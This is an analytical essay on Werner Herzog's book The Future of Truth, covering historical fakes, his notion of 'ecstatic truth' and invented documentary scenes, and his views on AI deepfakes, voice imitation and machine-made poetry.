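# Werner Herzog's The Future of Truth: Fakes, Artificial Intelligence and "Ecstatic Truth"

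## What the book is and what it contains

*The Future of Truth* is a short book of essays by the German filmmaker Werner Herzog about what truth is, how people have faked it, and what becomes of the search for it now that computers can imitate faces and voices. Herzog was born in Munich in 1942, made his first film in 1961, and has made more than seventy since, according to the American publisher's page for the book (Penguin Random House, 2025). His films include documentaries, such as *Grizzly Man*, and feature films, such as *Aguirre, the Wrath of God*, but he has never kept the two apart. He has put scripted scenes and made-up quotations into documentaries, and he once called *Fitzcarraldo*, a feature film, his greatest documentary. He seeks what he calls "ecstatic truth", a truth that an artist reaches through invention and that facts alone do not show.

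The Munich publisher Carl Hanser brought the book out in February 2024 as *Die Zukunft der Wahrheit*. Michael Hofmann, a German-born poet who writes in English, translated it. Penguin Press published the translation in the United States on 30 September 2025, and The Bodley Head published it in Britain in October. Herzog signed the foreword in Los Angeles in July 2023, about eight months after the release of ChatGPT, so his remarks about artificial intelligence describe the systems of roughly that time. Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* (2026) is a different book. Rosenbaum admitted within days of its publication that it contained quotations invented by AI.

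The book has eleven chapters in little more than a hundred pages, and it sets memories of film shoots beside opera, astronomy and ancient history. Zenou (2025), who interviewed Herzog for the magazine *UnHerd*, aptly calls it a "collage". Herzog insists that it is not a self-help book, although one late chapter gives advice. He also concedes that he cannot "engage in the philosophical debate about truth", as Felix Haas notes in his review for World Literature Today, *The Future of Truth by Werner Herzog*.

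### From the broken mirror to the rented family

Two small stories come before the first chapter. One, the epigraph, is a Persian legend in which God looks into a great mirror, sees the truth, and drops the mirror, which breaks into a thousand pieces. People fight over the shards. They look into them, see themselves, and think they have seen the truth.

The other story comes from *Fitzcarraldo* (1982), a film about a man who wants to bring opera to the Amazon and has some eight hundred Indigenous people drag a steamship over a mountain. Near the end, with the ship damaged and his plan in ruins, Fitzcarraldo tells a rubber baron about a French trapper who walked west from Montreal and became the first white man to see Niagara. Nobody at home believed in waterfalls that big. As Herzog (2025) retells it in *The Future of Truth*, when they asked the trapper for proof, he answered, "My proof is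 that I have seen them." Unlike the people with the shards, who are sincere but mistaken, the trapper is right, though he cannot prove it. Readers side with him only because they know Niagara exists, but his listeners did not know that and could have heard the same answer from a liar.

In "What Is Truth?", the first chapter of *Die Zukunft der Wahrheit*, Herzog admits that nobody knows the answer, not philosophers, mathematicians or the pope, and least of all himself. He describes truth as an uncertain journey into the half-light of an endless forest rather than a fixed destination that people will one day reach, and he holds that this journey separates people from the cows in the pasture. He then turns to forged videos, a synthetic conversation between imitations of his own voice and a Slovenian philosopher's, and measurements suggesting that the most outrageous claims spread three times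 as fast as correct ones. He also expects the technological utopias of the twenty-first century, including the settlement of space, to collapse as communism and fascism, the social utopias of the twentieth, did.

Part of his case against space travel is arithmetic. To bring a ship to a tenth of the speed of light on conventional fuel, he writes, its crew would have to burn the Earth, the solar system, the Milky Way and every galaxy visible to the eye. It sounds like one of his inventions, but the sum works out. A rocket's mass at the start must exceed its mass at the end by a factor of e^(Δv/u), where Δv is the speed it gains and u is the speed of its exhaust. With a gain of 30,000 kilometres per second and an exhaust speed of about 4.5, which is near the best that chemical engines manage, the factor is a number about 2,900 digits long. The mass of the observable universe in kilograms has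 fewer than sixty. (Herzog also calls Alpha Centauri the nearest planet outside the solar system. It is a group of three stars.)

The second chapter, on the pig of Palermo, is two paragraphs long. A pig at a market in Palermo fell down a rubbish chute towards the sewers, and a metal grille stopped it. Nobody could get it out, but stallholders and customers threw it scraps, and it lived for several years. The chute had four sides, and the pig grew to fit. When it came out alive, it was shaped like a cube and "ghostly pale, translucent as a minnow", according to the passage quoted in Defector's *Werner Herzog’s New Book Tackles The Problem Of Truth*. Herzog uses the pig as an image of long-distance space travel. A voyage to Alpha Centauri would last many generations, and the crew would breed among themselves in a sealed vessel until their descendants arrived as misshapen and helpless as the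 pig.

Pressly (2026), in *Werner Herzog Between Fact and Fiction*, traced the pig story to a 1979 diary entry, which *The Paris Review* printed thirty years later and which also appeared in Herzog's published diaries. The story is very weak evidence about astronauts. Nobody can check it, and the biological comparison fails. A chute may deform a pig during its lifetime, but the pig's young do not inherit the shape, whereas the problem Herzog foresees for the crew is inbreeding. Herzog had already made the case against the voyage with calculations in the first chapter, and the pig adds a memorable image. Much of the book similarly uses strange stories to make points that are supported elsewhere or not at all.

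In the third chapter, "Philosophical Efforts", Herzog argues that the quest for truth brings people nearer to it, though they can never attain it. He likes the Greek word for truth, *aletheia*, which means roughly "the unconcealed", because it reminds him of a photograph appearing in the developing bath. The fourth chapter, "Axioms of Feelings", turns to opera. Herzog spends several pages on the preposterous plot of Verdi's *La forza del destino* and concludes, in words quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *Werner Herzog's truth*, that its story and emotions "are strangely accepted as true". The chapter's title refers to the axioms that mathematicians accept without proof and build on, and Herzog suggests that an opera audience accepts feelings in the same way.

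The fifth chapter turns to deliberate deceptions. Family Romance is a Japanese agency that hires out actors to stand in for missing relatives and friends, and Herzog made a feature film about it that some reviewers took for a documentary. A few years later, Japan's state broadcaster wanted to film one of the agency's customers, and the owner supplied an actor instead. According to Tertulia Moderna's *Book Review* (2026), the owner defended himself by saying that a real customer would have lied to save face, while an actor who had comforted lonely people hundreds of times could tell the truth about them.

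### Six historical fakes

The sixth chapter, "Fake News: A Brief History", fills almost a quarter of the book. The German edition's contents list has six episodes: Ramses II, Numa Pompilius, Nero, the Donation of Constantine, Potemkin's villages and Bokassa's daughters. Haas counted five in the English edition, from Ramses II to shortly after Potemkin. The translation may have dropped one, but Haas's count is weak evidence of that, because Haas also mistook the tenth chapter for the last in the same review, though there is an eleventh.

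Ramses II of Egypt fought the Hittites at Kadesh, in Syria, and proclaimed a great victory. Herzog dates the battle to 1275 BCE and calls it "inconclusive at best", in a line quoted in Kirkus Reviews' *The Future of Truth*. BookBeat's *Leonardos Fahrrad*, a page on Peter Köhler's German collection of famous hoaxes, presents the same victory report, carved in stone, as the first false report on record. Roman writers linked two deceptions to Numa Pompilius, the legendary second king of Rome. They said he pretended to meet the nymph Egeria at night so that his people would accept his religious laws, and that centuries later somebody dug up books supposedly by him, which the Senate burned.

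After Nero's suicide in 68 CE, impostors appeared in Asia Minor and northern Greece and fooled his former subjects, who wined and dined them. This was not difficult, because few provincials had ever seen the emperor up close. The historian Tacitus records that the first impostor looked like Nero and, like him, could sing and play the lyre. A passing Roman governor had this impostor killed and sent the remains to Asia and on to Rome, where people could see that he was not Nero. According to Herzog, the authorities exposed and beheaded the first two impostors, but this did little to weaken the belief that Nero would return. *Legendary filmmaker Werner Herzog on the ‘phenomenal stupidities’ of his beloved L.A* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him as writing that this expectation lasted into the fifth century. Herzog compares it to the cult of Elvis Presley.

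The Donation of Constantine lasted much longer. It was a forged decree, probably from the eighth century, in which the emperor Constantine supposedly gave the pope authority over Rome and the western empire. Medieval popes used it against secular rulers. In 1440 the scholar Lorenzo Valla showed from its Latin that nobody in Constantine's time could have written it.

Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have put up sham villages along Catherine the Great's route to the Crimea in 1787, to impress her with the prosperity of her new lands. Historians now think his enemies exaggerated the story or made most of it up.

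The last case is from the twentieth century. Jean-Bédel Bokassa, the ruler of the Central African Republic, had fathered a daughter in Vietnam while serving there with the French army, and in 1970 he ordered a search for her. According to was.media's *5 stories from the life of outrageous African emperor*, a popular chronology, the French consulate found a girl who looked plausible, paid her, and passed her off as the lost Martine. She was received as a princess in Bangui, the capital. The fraud was discovered when the real Martine turned up in Vietnam. Bokassa showed no anger, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Emperor’ Bokassa Ends Exile, Is Arrested in His Homeland* reports, and announced that he would accept the impostor as his own. He formally adopted her in February 1971, which presumably explains the plural in Herzog's heading.

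Herzog's list shows, as he intends, that fake news is ancient, but the cases are less alike than his heading suggests. Ramses lied to his subjects, whereas Potemkin's empress and Bokassa were themselves deceived, and the false Neros impersonated a dead ruler. Winand (2023) also compared ancient and modern fakery in *Le faux, le vrai, le moins vrai, le moins faux*, opening a study of ancient Egypt and classical antiquity with social networks, populism and AI.

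The six episodes cannot establish that new tools change nothing. Ramses needed temple walls and stonecutters, and a false Nero needed the right face, whereas a forger with a computer can make any number of faces in an afternoon and send them everywhere at once. A list of famous fakes also includes only those that somebody caught, so it gives no idea how many succeeded. Herzog does not claim that nothing has changed, and his first chapter points the other way. The publisher's description in Southbank Centre's *The Future of Truth, by Werner Herzog* comes closer to that claim, with ancient rulers lying "in the same way as governments do today". The motive may well be the same, but the history does not cover cost and speed, which are a separate question.

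### From alien abduction to the last two sentences

In the seventh chapter, Herzog writes gently about people who believe that aliens have abducted them. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Werner Herzog Is Ready for the Post-Truth World*, he grants that such a claim is not true just because somebody makes it, but adds that the person need not be lying. Like the trapper, the abductee can only say "I have seen them", but nobody can check the abductee's claim the way they could check the trapper's by going to Niagara. Herzog offers no rule for telling the two cases apart. He is more interested in the wish to believe, which he also finds among opera lovers, followers of professional wrestling and victims of pyramid schemes.

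In the eighth chapter, "Ecstatic Truth", Herzog defends his own fabrications. One example, which The Battleground's *Lying About Lying* (2024) relates from the German edition, is from his documentary *Little Dieter Needs to Fly* (1997). A former prisoner of war comes home and repeatedly locks and unlocks his doors, a ritual that Herzog made up. The ninth chapter, "The Post-Truth Era", collects recent forgeries, many of them made by AI.

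The tenth chapter, "What Is to Be Done?", is eight pages long, and half of it is still about deception. Herzog discusses the forged Hitler diaries, the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened some of its listeners, and Arthur Conan Doyle's belief that the escape artist Harry Houdini had supernatural powers. Doyle resembles the abductees in that even Houdini could not persuade him that it was all trickery. Herzog then gives his advice, which is mostly to read, to walk and to be suspicious.

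The eleventh chapter has the same title as the book and consists of two sentences. "Truth has no future, but truth has no past either," Herzog writes, and then he insists that people must not give up the search for it. The line is puzzling on its own, but the earlier chapters partly explain it. The first chapter describes truth as a movement towards something out of reach, and such a movement does not belong to one period more than another. The history of fakes explains the claim about the past, since Herzog finds no honest age before the internet from which the present could have declined.

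## What "ecstatic truth" means and how it differs from deception

Herzog first set out the idea in full on 30 April 1999 at the Walker Art Center in Minneapolis, where he read out a twelve-point manifesto, the Minnesota Declaration, before a public conversation with the film critic Roger Ebert. He used it to criticize cinéma vérité, a documentary style that aims to observe events as they happen, with little staging. Herzog (1999), in *Werner Herzog Reads His Minnesota Declaration*, likened its film-makers to tourists who photograph ruins and said they reach only "the truth of accountants", by which he means mere factual correctness. He said cinema also has a "poetic, ecstatic truth", which film-makers can reach "only through fabrication and imagination and stylization". Several of the other points are jokes. Fraser, in *At the Heart of Werner Herzog’s Brilliance, an Uncomfortable Relationship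 with Truth*, reports that Herzog came up with the Declaration after a sleepless transatlantic flight, a bad nature film on television and some pornography.

Eight years later, Herzog linked the idea to an older tradition. A festival in Milan had asked him to speak about the Absolute, but in *On the Absolute, the Sublime, and Ecstatic Truth* (Herzog, 2010) he talked about the sublime instead, relying chiefly on Longinus, the name scholars use for the unknown author of an ancient Greek treatise on the subject. Longinus held that great language puts its hearers into *ekstasis*, literally a stepping outside oneself, rather than persuading them. Herzog borrowed the word for rare moments in film. In the book he finds the same experience among late medieval mystics, and long before, he had made *The Great Ecstasy of Woodcarver Steiner*, a documentary about Walter Steiner, a ski jumper who seemed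 to him to reach it in flight. *The Great Ecstasy of Werner Herzog* (2020), a philosophical chapter named after that film, argues that viewers, too, must step outside the everyday before a film can reveal anything to them. "Ecstatic" therefore describes how a truth reaches somebody rather than what makes it true, and most of the problems with the idea come from that difference.

The Milan speech also dwells on *aletheia*, or unconcealment, the basis of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's account of truth. In that account, according to Defector, people take part in bringing things to light and must sometimes conceal one thing to illuminate another. This idea suits a director who rearranges what he films. Herzog's comparison of unconcealment to developing a photograph suits him less well, because developing only brings out an image that light from a real object has already left on the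 film.

In the Declaration, artists can reach ecstatic truth, but in the book, people search for truth without ever reaching it. These views are compatible if a film offers only glimpses of truth. Ben Sixsmith reads Herzog this way in the Washington Examiner's *Werner Herzog's types of truth*, describing ecstatic truth as something a walker sees appear and disappear behind the trees. Pressly suspects that Herzog cares so much about the quest that its object might just as well have been beauty or authenticity.

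### The argument and Herzog's own examples

Herzog never lays the idea out as an argument, but his speech and his book contain one:

1. Facts alone do not illuminate.
2. An invention can show something real that the facts leave hidden.
3. The viewer completes the work in imagination.
4. So invention can serve truth.

Herzog's usual example of facts that don't illuminate is the telephone directory. Herzog (2017), in *Werner Herzog Makes Trump-Era Addition to His Minnesota Declaration*, grants that Manhattan's has four million correct entries, but asks whether anyone can learn from it why Jonathan Smith "cries into his pillow every night". This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that having many correct statements is enough, but the reason Smith cries is also a fact. It is missing because directories list addresses, and a neighbour might supply it without inventing anything.

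Herzog makes an exception for the names of Holocaust victims. According to Defector, he grants them a "transcendent factuality" that the entries in a phone book lack. The two lists look much the same on paper, but readers know a further fact about the victims: what happened to them. The list of victims has its force only because the names are real. One invented name would damage it and help those who deny the murders.

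One of Herzog's best stories about truth contains no invention, assuming it happened. In the Milan speech (*Works by Werner Herzog*), he recalls taking two Machiguenga men from the Peruvian jungle to Lima to ask the president for title to their people's land. Their village was not sure that the ocean existed or that it was salty. The men waded into the Pacific up to their armpits in new jeans, tasted the water, and filled a clean wine bottle to carry home. Herzog asked whether this was not just a part of the truth. They said no, if there was a bottle of seawater, then the whole ocean must be true. So facts can illuminate if someone picks the right ones and the audience knows what they mean. Directors of cinéma vérité could agree, since they also choose what to show and discard most of their footage.

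Herzog makes a stronger case for invention with examples from art. He points out that in Michelangelo's *Pietà* the dead Christ is a man of 33, while his mother, who holds him, looks 17. He says this is not a lie, because it brings out the innermost truth about both of them. In Verdi's *La forza del destino*, a lover throws down his pistol in surrender, it goes off and kills his sweetheart's father, and the dead man's son later swears friendship to the killer without recognising him. Herzog says the music makes an audience accept this.

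Herzog is right about both works, but neither deceives anybody. Visitors to St Peter's can see how young Michelangelo's Mary is, and nobody leaves the opera house taking the pistol scene for fact. Both works are good evidence that a departure from fact can carry meaning, but they do not help to defend a departure that the audience cannot detect.

The door scene in *Little Dieter Needs to Fly* is one of those. Dieter Dengler, a German-born pilot in the US Navy, crashed in Laos, was tortured in captivity and escaped through the jungle. According to Defector, Herzog had him compulsively lock and unlock doors to show on screen a character that Herzog had come to know in conversation. An essay in the magazine Full Stop quotes Herzog's defence of another invented scene, in his later feature film about Dengler: "I intensify the character". Herzog also directed Dengler's storytelling. In WNYC Studios'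 *Werner Herzog Defends His “Ecstatic” Approach to the Truth*, a 2023 radio interview, he recalls that Dengler first told the central story for 42 minutes without a break, and that they repeated it five times until it was short and intense. Those retakes condensed a true account, but Herzog invented the habit with the doors, so viewers learn what freedom meant to Dengler through a false picture of what he did when he came home.

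*Lessons of Darkness* (1992), about the burning oil wells of Kuwait, is harder to defend. It opens with the sentence "The collapse of the stellar universe will occur—like creation—in grandiose splendor", attributed to the French philosopher Blaise Pascal, but Herzog wrote it himself. He explained in Milan that the quotation lifts spectators to a height before the first image, and that he keeps them there until the end. Perhaps it does lift them, but the sentence would be the same without Pascal's name, which Herzog admits in the book he used to "give the quote the gravity it needs". He was borrowing Pascal's authority, as the forger of the Donation of Constantine borrowed an emperor's, and the name reveals nothing hidden about Kuwait or the stars.

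To describe the viewer's role, Herzog quotes Longinus on the listener whose soul swells with pride, as if it had itself created what it hears. The book also gives a more everyday example, which The New Republic reproduces. When the lovers in a romantic comedy separate, viewers mentally leave the film for a moment and imagine how the two might reunite, until the film catches up with them. Herzog calls what they imagine a "second film" and says that cinema really begins there.

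This describes watching a film well, but people fill in a swindler's story in the same way. In *Family Romance, LLC*, his feature film about the Japanese agency that rents out relatives, Herzog does not tell the audience that they are watching actors play actors. "Everything in the film is a lie," he writes, though "the feelings are always authentic". Viewers no doubt feel them, but a viewer who mistakes the film for a documentary builds the second film around a family that does not exist, and sincere feelings are not evidence about the agency's real customers.

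Invention can still serve truth, as most novelists would agree, but that does not mean an artist may hide the invention from the audience.

### The willingness to be deceived

Herzog describes a "collective willingness to be transported" and traces it to the fear of death. People comfort themselves with the prospect of paradise, and he considers this readiness to deceive themselves part of human nature. He thinks religions have exploited it but have also kept people steady.

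One of Herzog's examples is a confession he heard while dressed as a Catholic priest for a part in someone else's film. A young man asked him to hear his sins, which included at least five adulteries. Herzog explained that he was only an actor, but the man insisted and agreed to Herzog's suggestion that they film it. Herzog then absolved him in Latin. The man was thrilled and refused payment, and Herzog concludes that confessing to an actor was more liberating than a real confession. The New Republic's reviewer wonders whether any of this took place. If it did, Herzog did not deceive the man, who knew he was an actor.

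The believers in Herzog's book differ in whether they would carry on if they learned the truth. Opera-goers would, and so would most wrestling fans, who know that the fights are scripted. Investors in a pyramid scheme would want their money back. People who believe in an afterlife are not pretending, and their comfort depends on the belief. People who report being abducted by aliens may be mistaken without anyone having deceived them. Herzog groups pretence, faith, error and fraud together, but only pretence gives a film-maker anything like permission to invent.

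### What separates the inventions from fraud

Herzog's usual defence is that he always makes his inventions public. He writes that what is critical about the Pascal line is "that I told the media". Sixsmith objects that the viewer may never have heard about it. The Full Stop essay notes that the truth about Dengler's doors is in the DVD extras, and contrasts this with Tim O'Brien's Vietnam novel *The Things They Carried*, which discusses the difference between "story-truth" and "happening-truth" in its own pages. If the admission has to be in the work itself, *Little Dieter*, *Lessons of Darkness* and *Family Romance, LLC* do not meet that standard.

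Admitting an invention later still distinguishes it somewhat from fraud. A fraud stops working when its victims find out, but Fraser knows about the inventions in *Little Dieter* and still calls the film Herzog's masterpiece. The Pascal attribution loses more of its effect, because a viewer who knows who wrote the line no longer feels Pascal's authority behind it. Herzog has moved towards labelling his inventions more plainly. On an American talk show in 2022, he said that, with so much fake news about, "you have to tell what is happening and what is my own invention".

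A label also lets the audience consent to invention. David Remnick, the editor of *The New Yorker*, told Herzog in the radio interview that he would gladly print such work but might call it fiction, and Herzog had no objection. *Fitzcarraldo* clearly meets this standard, as does *Invincible* (2001), in which a Jewish strongman works for a clairvoyant. Zenou points out that the real strongman never met him. *Little Dieter* fails because people watched it as a documentary. *Family Romance, LLC* is a feature film, but it fails for anyone who did not realise this. *Lessons of Darkness* is a mixed case because Herzog labelled it science fiction, and a viewer may accept an imaginary planet on those terms without agreeing to a false quotation from a real philosopher.

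Others distinguish ecstatic truth from deception by the maker's purpose. The journalist Eric Schlosser, replying to the Declaration in the Walker Art Center's *What Is Truth in an Age of "Alternative Facts"?*, wrote that artists' stylistic choices "pale in importance" beside the lies people spread for power, control and profit. Herzog makes a similar distinction when he says that he invents in a way that is "not lying at you". The Battleground takes "lying at you" to mean deceiving an audience for strategic ends. All of Herzog's films probably meet this standard. But viewers cannot inspect a director's motives, and many deceivers have had good ones, as Numa did when he told his story about the nymph to give Rome its religion.

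Not everything Herzog says about his work serves a good purpose, either. He brought some 13,000 rats to the Netherlands for *Nosferatu* (1979). The writer Maarten 't Hart, who looked after them, estimated that about 5,000 had already died of hunger and cannibalism when he took over. Full Stop contrasts this with Herzog's cheerful remark about the rats decades later: "We lost not one." If 't Hart is right, the remark is false, and it protects Herzog without illuminating anything.

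Fidelity to the subject is a more useful test because other people can apply it. The door scene does well on this test, since Dengler had been a prisoner, Herzog had listened to him at length, and Dengler acted out the scene himself. The Pascal line does badly because it misreports what Pascal wrote.

*Land of Silence and Darkness* (1971) is a worse case. Fini Straubinger, who lost her sight and hearing as a teenager, says in the film that she remembers the ecstasy on the faces of ski jumpers she watched as a child. David Trotter, reviewing Herzog's memoir for the London Review of Books in 2023, points out that she had never been near a ski slope and that Herzog wrote the words. Herzog himself had dreamed as a boy of becoming a champion ski flyer. When Straubinger speaks for herself later in the film, she describes the "terrible loneliness" of the deaf-blind. She cooperated with Herzog, but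 he presented his own longing as her memory.

An invention can be true to its subject even when the artist is dishonest with the audience by not being open about it. The door scene is a faithful portrait, but its first viewers had no way of knowing it was staged. Because fraud is a failure of honesty, Herzog cannot answer a charge of fraud by pointing only to the deeper truth of his inventions.

### The visionary and the propagandist

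Pressly objects on political grounds, asking what separates a director who fabricates to win people over to a private vision from the propagandists and conspiracy theorists who use similar means. He finds it too easy to answer that Herzog films cave paintings and ski jumpers while propagandists imitate cable news. He wants to know "what makes one deep truth truer than another".

Herzog told Zenou in an interview that he was speaking "purely of art", and that political journalists had better check their facts and not mislead anyone. That rule is sensible, but some of his documentaries are hard to classify as either art or journalism. *Lessons of Darkness* is about a war, and Trotter complains that it never tells viewers they are in Kuwait and avoids the war's causes and who was responsible. Herzog's defence is that television had missed "an event of cosmic dimensions". This was reasonable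 enough in 1992, when most of the audience had seen the war on the news and knew where it happened and who was to blame, but someone watching the film today may not know either.

Openness about staging is a better way to distinguish the honest visionary from the propagandist. A propagandist who announced that the footage was staged would defeat the purpose, but Herzog could say so in the closing titles of *Little Dieter* and lose very little. Openness does not help to choose between two honest visionaries, and Herzog offers less help with that choice. Pressly concludes that ecstatic truth, if it is a truth, is one in which a person "must believe but cannot know".

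Sixsmith's objection concerns the facts themselves. He proposes to replace the truth of accountants with "the truth of detectives", arguing that broad truths spread out from narrow ones. Poets and painters may reflect on what murder means, but nobody calls a poet after a murder, and not only because people want the killer in jail. Fraser quotes a related worry that the critic Ian Buruma had raised about *Little Dieter*, that if so much is invented, perhaps Dengler never crashed in Laos, or never existed. Fraser gives a good reply, made up largely of accountant's truths, that Dengler did exist and did suffer, and that Herzog captured his experience.

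Herzog can concede much of this. He has said since the Milan speech that facts have "normative power", meaning roughly that people have to go by them, and he has no patience with Holocaust deniers. When Remnick read him a review that doubted his memoir, he answered that it had been fact-checked from every side, and added, "I did move a ship over a mountain, period." Unlike an opera, a documentary portrait has to be based on a true story, because an invented scene is only as good as what the director knows about the person.

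Trotter complains that Herzog shows almost no curiosity about how people recognise an ecstatic truth. Herzog offers an answer of sorts in a short text on the Dutch printmaker Hercules Segers, who almost certainly never saw the mountains he etched. He writes that the pictures cause an illumination and "we instantly know" that their truth is ecstatic. But the people in the Persian legend at the front of his book also felt certain at once when they looked into their shards. Longinus doesn't help either, because he praised the sublime for overpowering its hearers, which a demagogue can also do.

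The best defense of Herzog starts from his view that the search for truth never ends. If so, viewers can treat a flash of recognition as a guess about a person or an event and check it as they learn more. The doors fit what is known of Dengler fairly well, but the ski jumpers don't fit what Straubinger says. Trotter instead finds the ecstasy of the film about Straubinger in the quick dots and dashes that the deaf-blind tap into one another's palms, which Herzog did not have to invent.

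## What Herzog says about AI fabrication and what he advises

Writing in 2023, Herzog makes three claims about AI in the book: people can use it to deceive, it only mimics, and it can offer ideas that nobody had thought of. He makes little effort to reconcile these claims.

### Deception

Herzog's first example of deception is hypothetical. He writes that anyone could now make a video of the American president ordering the National Guard to arrest all his opponents, with the president's pitch, accent and manner of speaking almost exactly right, and put it on the internet. According to The New Republic's reviewer, the ninth chapter adds real cases, including filters that make people on TikTok look younger, term papers written by ChatGPT, a digital double of the actor Bruce Willis, and pornographic deepfakes (synthetic images, videos or recordings that make people appear to do or say what they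 did not). Herzog also mentions imitations of himself. "You can find me (or 'me') reading children's books aloud," he writes. The harms in these examples differ greatly, because a term paper fools one teacher, while people might act on the president's fake order before anyone could correct it.

According to Pressly, the chapter ends abruptly after describing an AI-generated photo that had recently won an international photography contest. This is almost certainly *The Electrician*, a black-and-white portrait of two women by the Berlin artist Boris Eldagsen. It won a category of the Sony World Photography Awards in spring 2023, a few months before Herzog signed his foreword. Eldagsen turned down the prize and said he had entered to find out whether competitions were ready for AI images. Herzog could have explored this example further, since Eldagsen used a fake to reveal something true and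 then admitted it.

Herzog claims that the most outrageous assertions spread three times as fast as correct ones, and he mentions statistically verifiable measurements without saying whose. The best-known are in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, who followed about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, all about stories that fact-checkers had examined. False stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted, and true ones took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Herzog has the direction right, but "three times" is not the study's main figure, and the study compared true stories with false ones, not with outrageous ones. It did find that the false stories were more novel and drew more surprise and disgust. Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data in 2021 and found that false stories spread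 in much the same pattern as true ones once they compared chains of equal size. The difference was that false stories reached more people. None of this is evidence about AI, because the data end before chatbots and convincing deepfakes became common, and people did most of the spreading.

### Mimicry

Herzog argues that AI only mimics, partly because he has heard it imitate him. He writes that in an endless online conversation between imitations of him and a Slovenian philosopher, the voices are very accurate and every sentence has correct grammar and vocabulary, but the talk is dead and without a soul.

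The philosopher is Slavoj Žižek, and the website is The Infinite Conversation, which the programmer Giacomo Miceli put online in October 2022. In his Scientific American article *What an Endless Conversation with Werner Herzog Can Teach Us about AI*, Miceli explains how he built it. He used a free speech-synthesis program and trained an existing voice model further on recordings of Herzog, whose interviews, voice-overs and audiobooks run to hundreds of hours. After each pass through the recordings, he could listen to samples and hear the voice improve. He then made a voice for Žižek. For the words, he used a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and trained it further on texts by each man. A simple program controlled the flow of the conversation. The computer could produce the dialogue, voices included, in less time than it takes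 to listen to it, so the conversation never had to end.

Miceli agrees with Herzog that some of the imitation dialogue is nonsense. The imitation Žižek calls Alfred Hitchcock a genius at one moment and a cynical manipulator at another, and the imitation Herzog sometimes speaks kindly of chickens, which the real Herzog notoriously hates. Listeners forgive this because they expect philosophy to be obscure and can mistake muddle for depth. Hundreds of them stayed for more than an hour, and some use the site to fall asleep. Miceli built it to warn that people who find this chatter plausible could also believe a fake speech by a politician. Herzog may be right that there is nothing behind the words, but they are no less dangerous for that, because a forger could fake a presidential order for arrests with one believable sentence that contains no new idea.

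His other example is a BBC programme in which a journalist interviewed a three-dimensional simulation of Charles Darwin. It spoke academic Oxford English, and its facial expressions reminded Herzog of bad actors in a bad Hollywood film. He correctly expected such figures to improve very quickly. According to TVBEurope's *BBC Question Time welcomes AI generated panellists*, the BBC put AI-generated panellists on its debate programme *Question Time* in May 2026 to show viewers how persuasive such images had become.

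Herzog was more troubled by the content of the simulation's answers. When it was asked about the climate catastrophe and how humanity might save itself, its answer was to build colonies on Mars for a million settlers. Herzog thinks it was parroting thin arguments and fashions from the internet. This is very plausible, since Elon Musk is well known for wanting to build a city of a million people on Mars. The example supports the charge of mimicry, but it also means that any flaw in the idea came from people.

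Herzog argues against a Martian city with distances, speeds and quantities of fuel, the sort of factual correctness he elsewhere dismisses as the truth of accountants. Such facts are the right way to test the idea, but his calculation about burning whole galaxies as fuel concerns a voyage to the stars. Alpha Centauri is roughly 180,000 times as far away as Mars is on average, and spacecraft have been reaching Mars in well under a year since the 1960s. The fuel calculation is therefore not a good argument against a Martian city, though there are good ones concerning radiation, air, food and money. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Herzog himself is keen to go to Mars and is still waiting for Musk to invite him.

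The ninth chapter also includes a few poems by AI, which Pressly calls "execrable". Herzog narrated the audiobook of *I Am Code* (2023), a collection that Brent Katz, Josh Morgenthau and Simon Rich produced with an OpenAI model, so the poems may come from there. In a 2024 experiment, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-experts poems by famous poets and imitations by ChatGPT. The participants did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, and rated the imitations higher for rhythm and beauty. This does not refute Herzog, since people can enjoy a poem that is empty, but it does mean that many readers cannot detect the deadness he finds in AI poetry.

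### Ideas that never occurred to us

Elsewhere, Herzog is much more hopeful. He writes that AI notices its occasional errors and arrives at strategies that no human programmed into it, "with a little pinch of chaos and imprecision", as in human nature. He expects enormous advances in biochemistry, robotics and quantum physics, and says AI "can offer us ideas and suggestions that never occurred to us".

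It is hard to see how a mere mimic could do that. This is partly because an idea can be new to one person and old to another, so a system that recombines what millions of people have written will often surprise any one of them. But AI can also go beyond recombination. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. The program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo on human games, then had it play against itself and learn from winning and losing. Miceli, by contrast, was trying to make something that sounded like Herzog, and the BBC wanted something that resembled Darwin.

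The two claims are compatible if "mimicry" describes what people have built certain systems to do, but not if it describes a limit on all AI, in which case the charge is false. Herzog could still maintain that a machine that finds a new move has nothing to say, because it does not mean anything by the move. But that is a claim about minds, and he would need to argue for it, which the book does not do.

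Defector's reviewer notes that Herzog is most drawn to the errors AI developers are working hardest to remove, such as hallucinations, the falsehoods that language models produce in the same confident tone as facts. This interest fits his search for ecstatic truth, but an error can help that search only if someone recognises it as one. A person who looks up a medicine and gets an invented dose will be misled if they take it as fact.

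Pressly finds no view in the AI chapter. It is one of the few that Herzog seems to have written specially for the book, so Pressly hoped it would explain what machine fabrication means for ecstatic truth. Instead he found "a brief catalog of things that LLMs are OK at", namely the poems and the photo. He wishes Herzog had discussed whether a language model can be original, the fact that it does not live in or perceive the world it writes about, and the environmental harm. He thinks that harm ought to bother Herzog, who considers it grotesque to abandon the only habitable planet people will ever have.

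Pressly's complaint is fair to the chapter but a little unfair to the book. In the first chapter, Herzog says that the imitations contain no new ideas and that the simulated Darwin talks nonsense because it learned only from the internet. But he never connects that judgement with his hope for ideas that never occurred to us. A page on how the two fit together would have answered most of the complaint.

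### Whether people will adapt

Herzog is confident that people will cope. According to The New Republic's review, he thinks they will get used to the internet as they got used to radio and television. He points out that Holocaust deniers have not won, and that the public has faced up to some of the falsehoods behind the invasion of Iraq.

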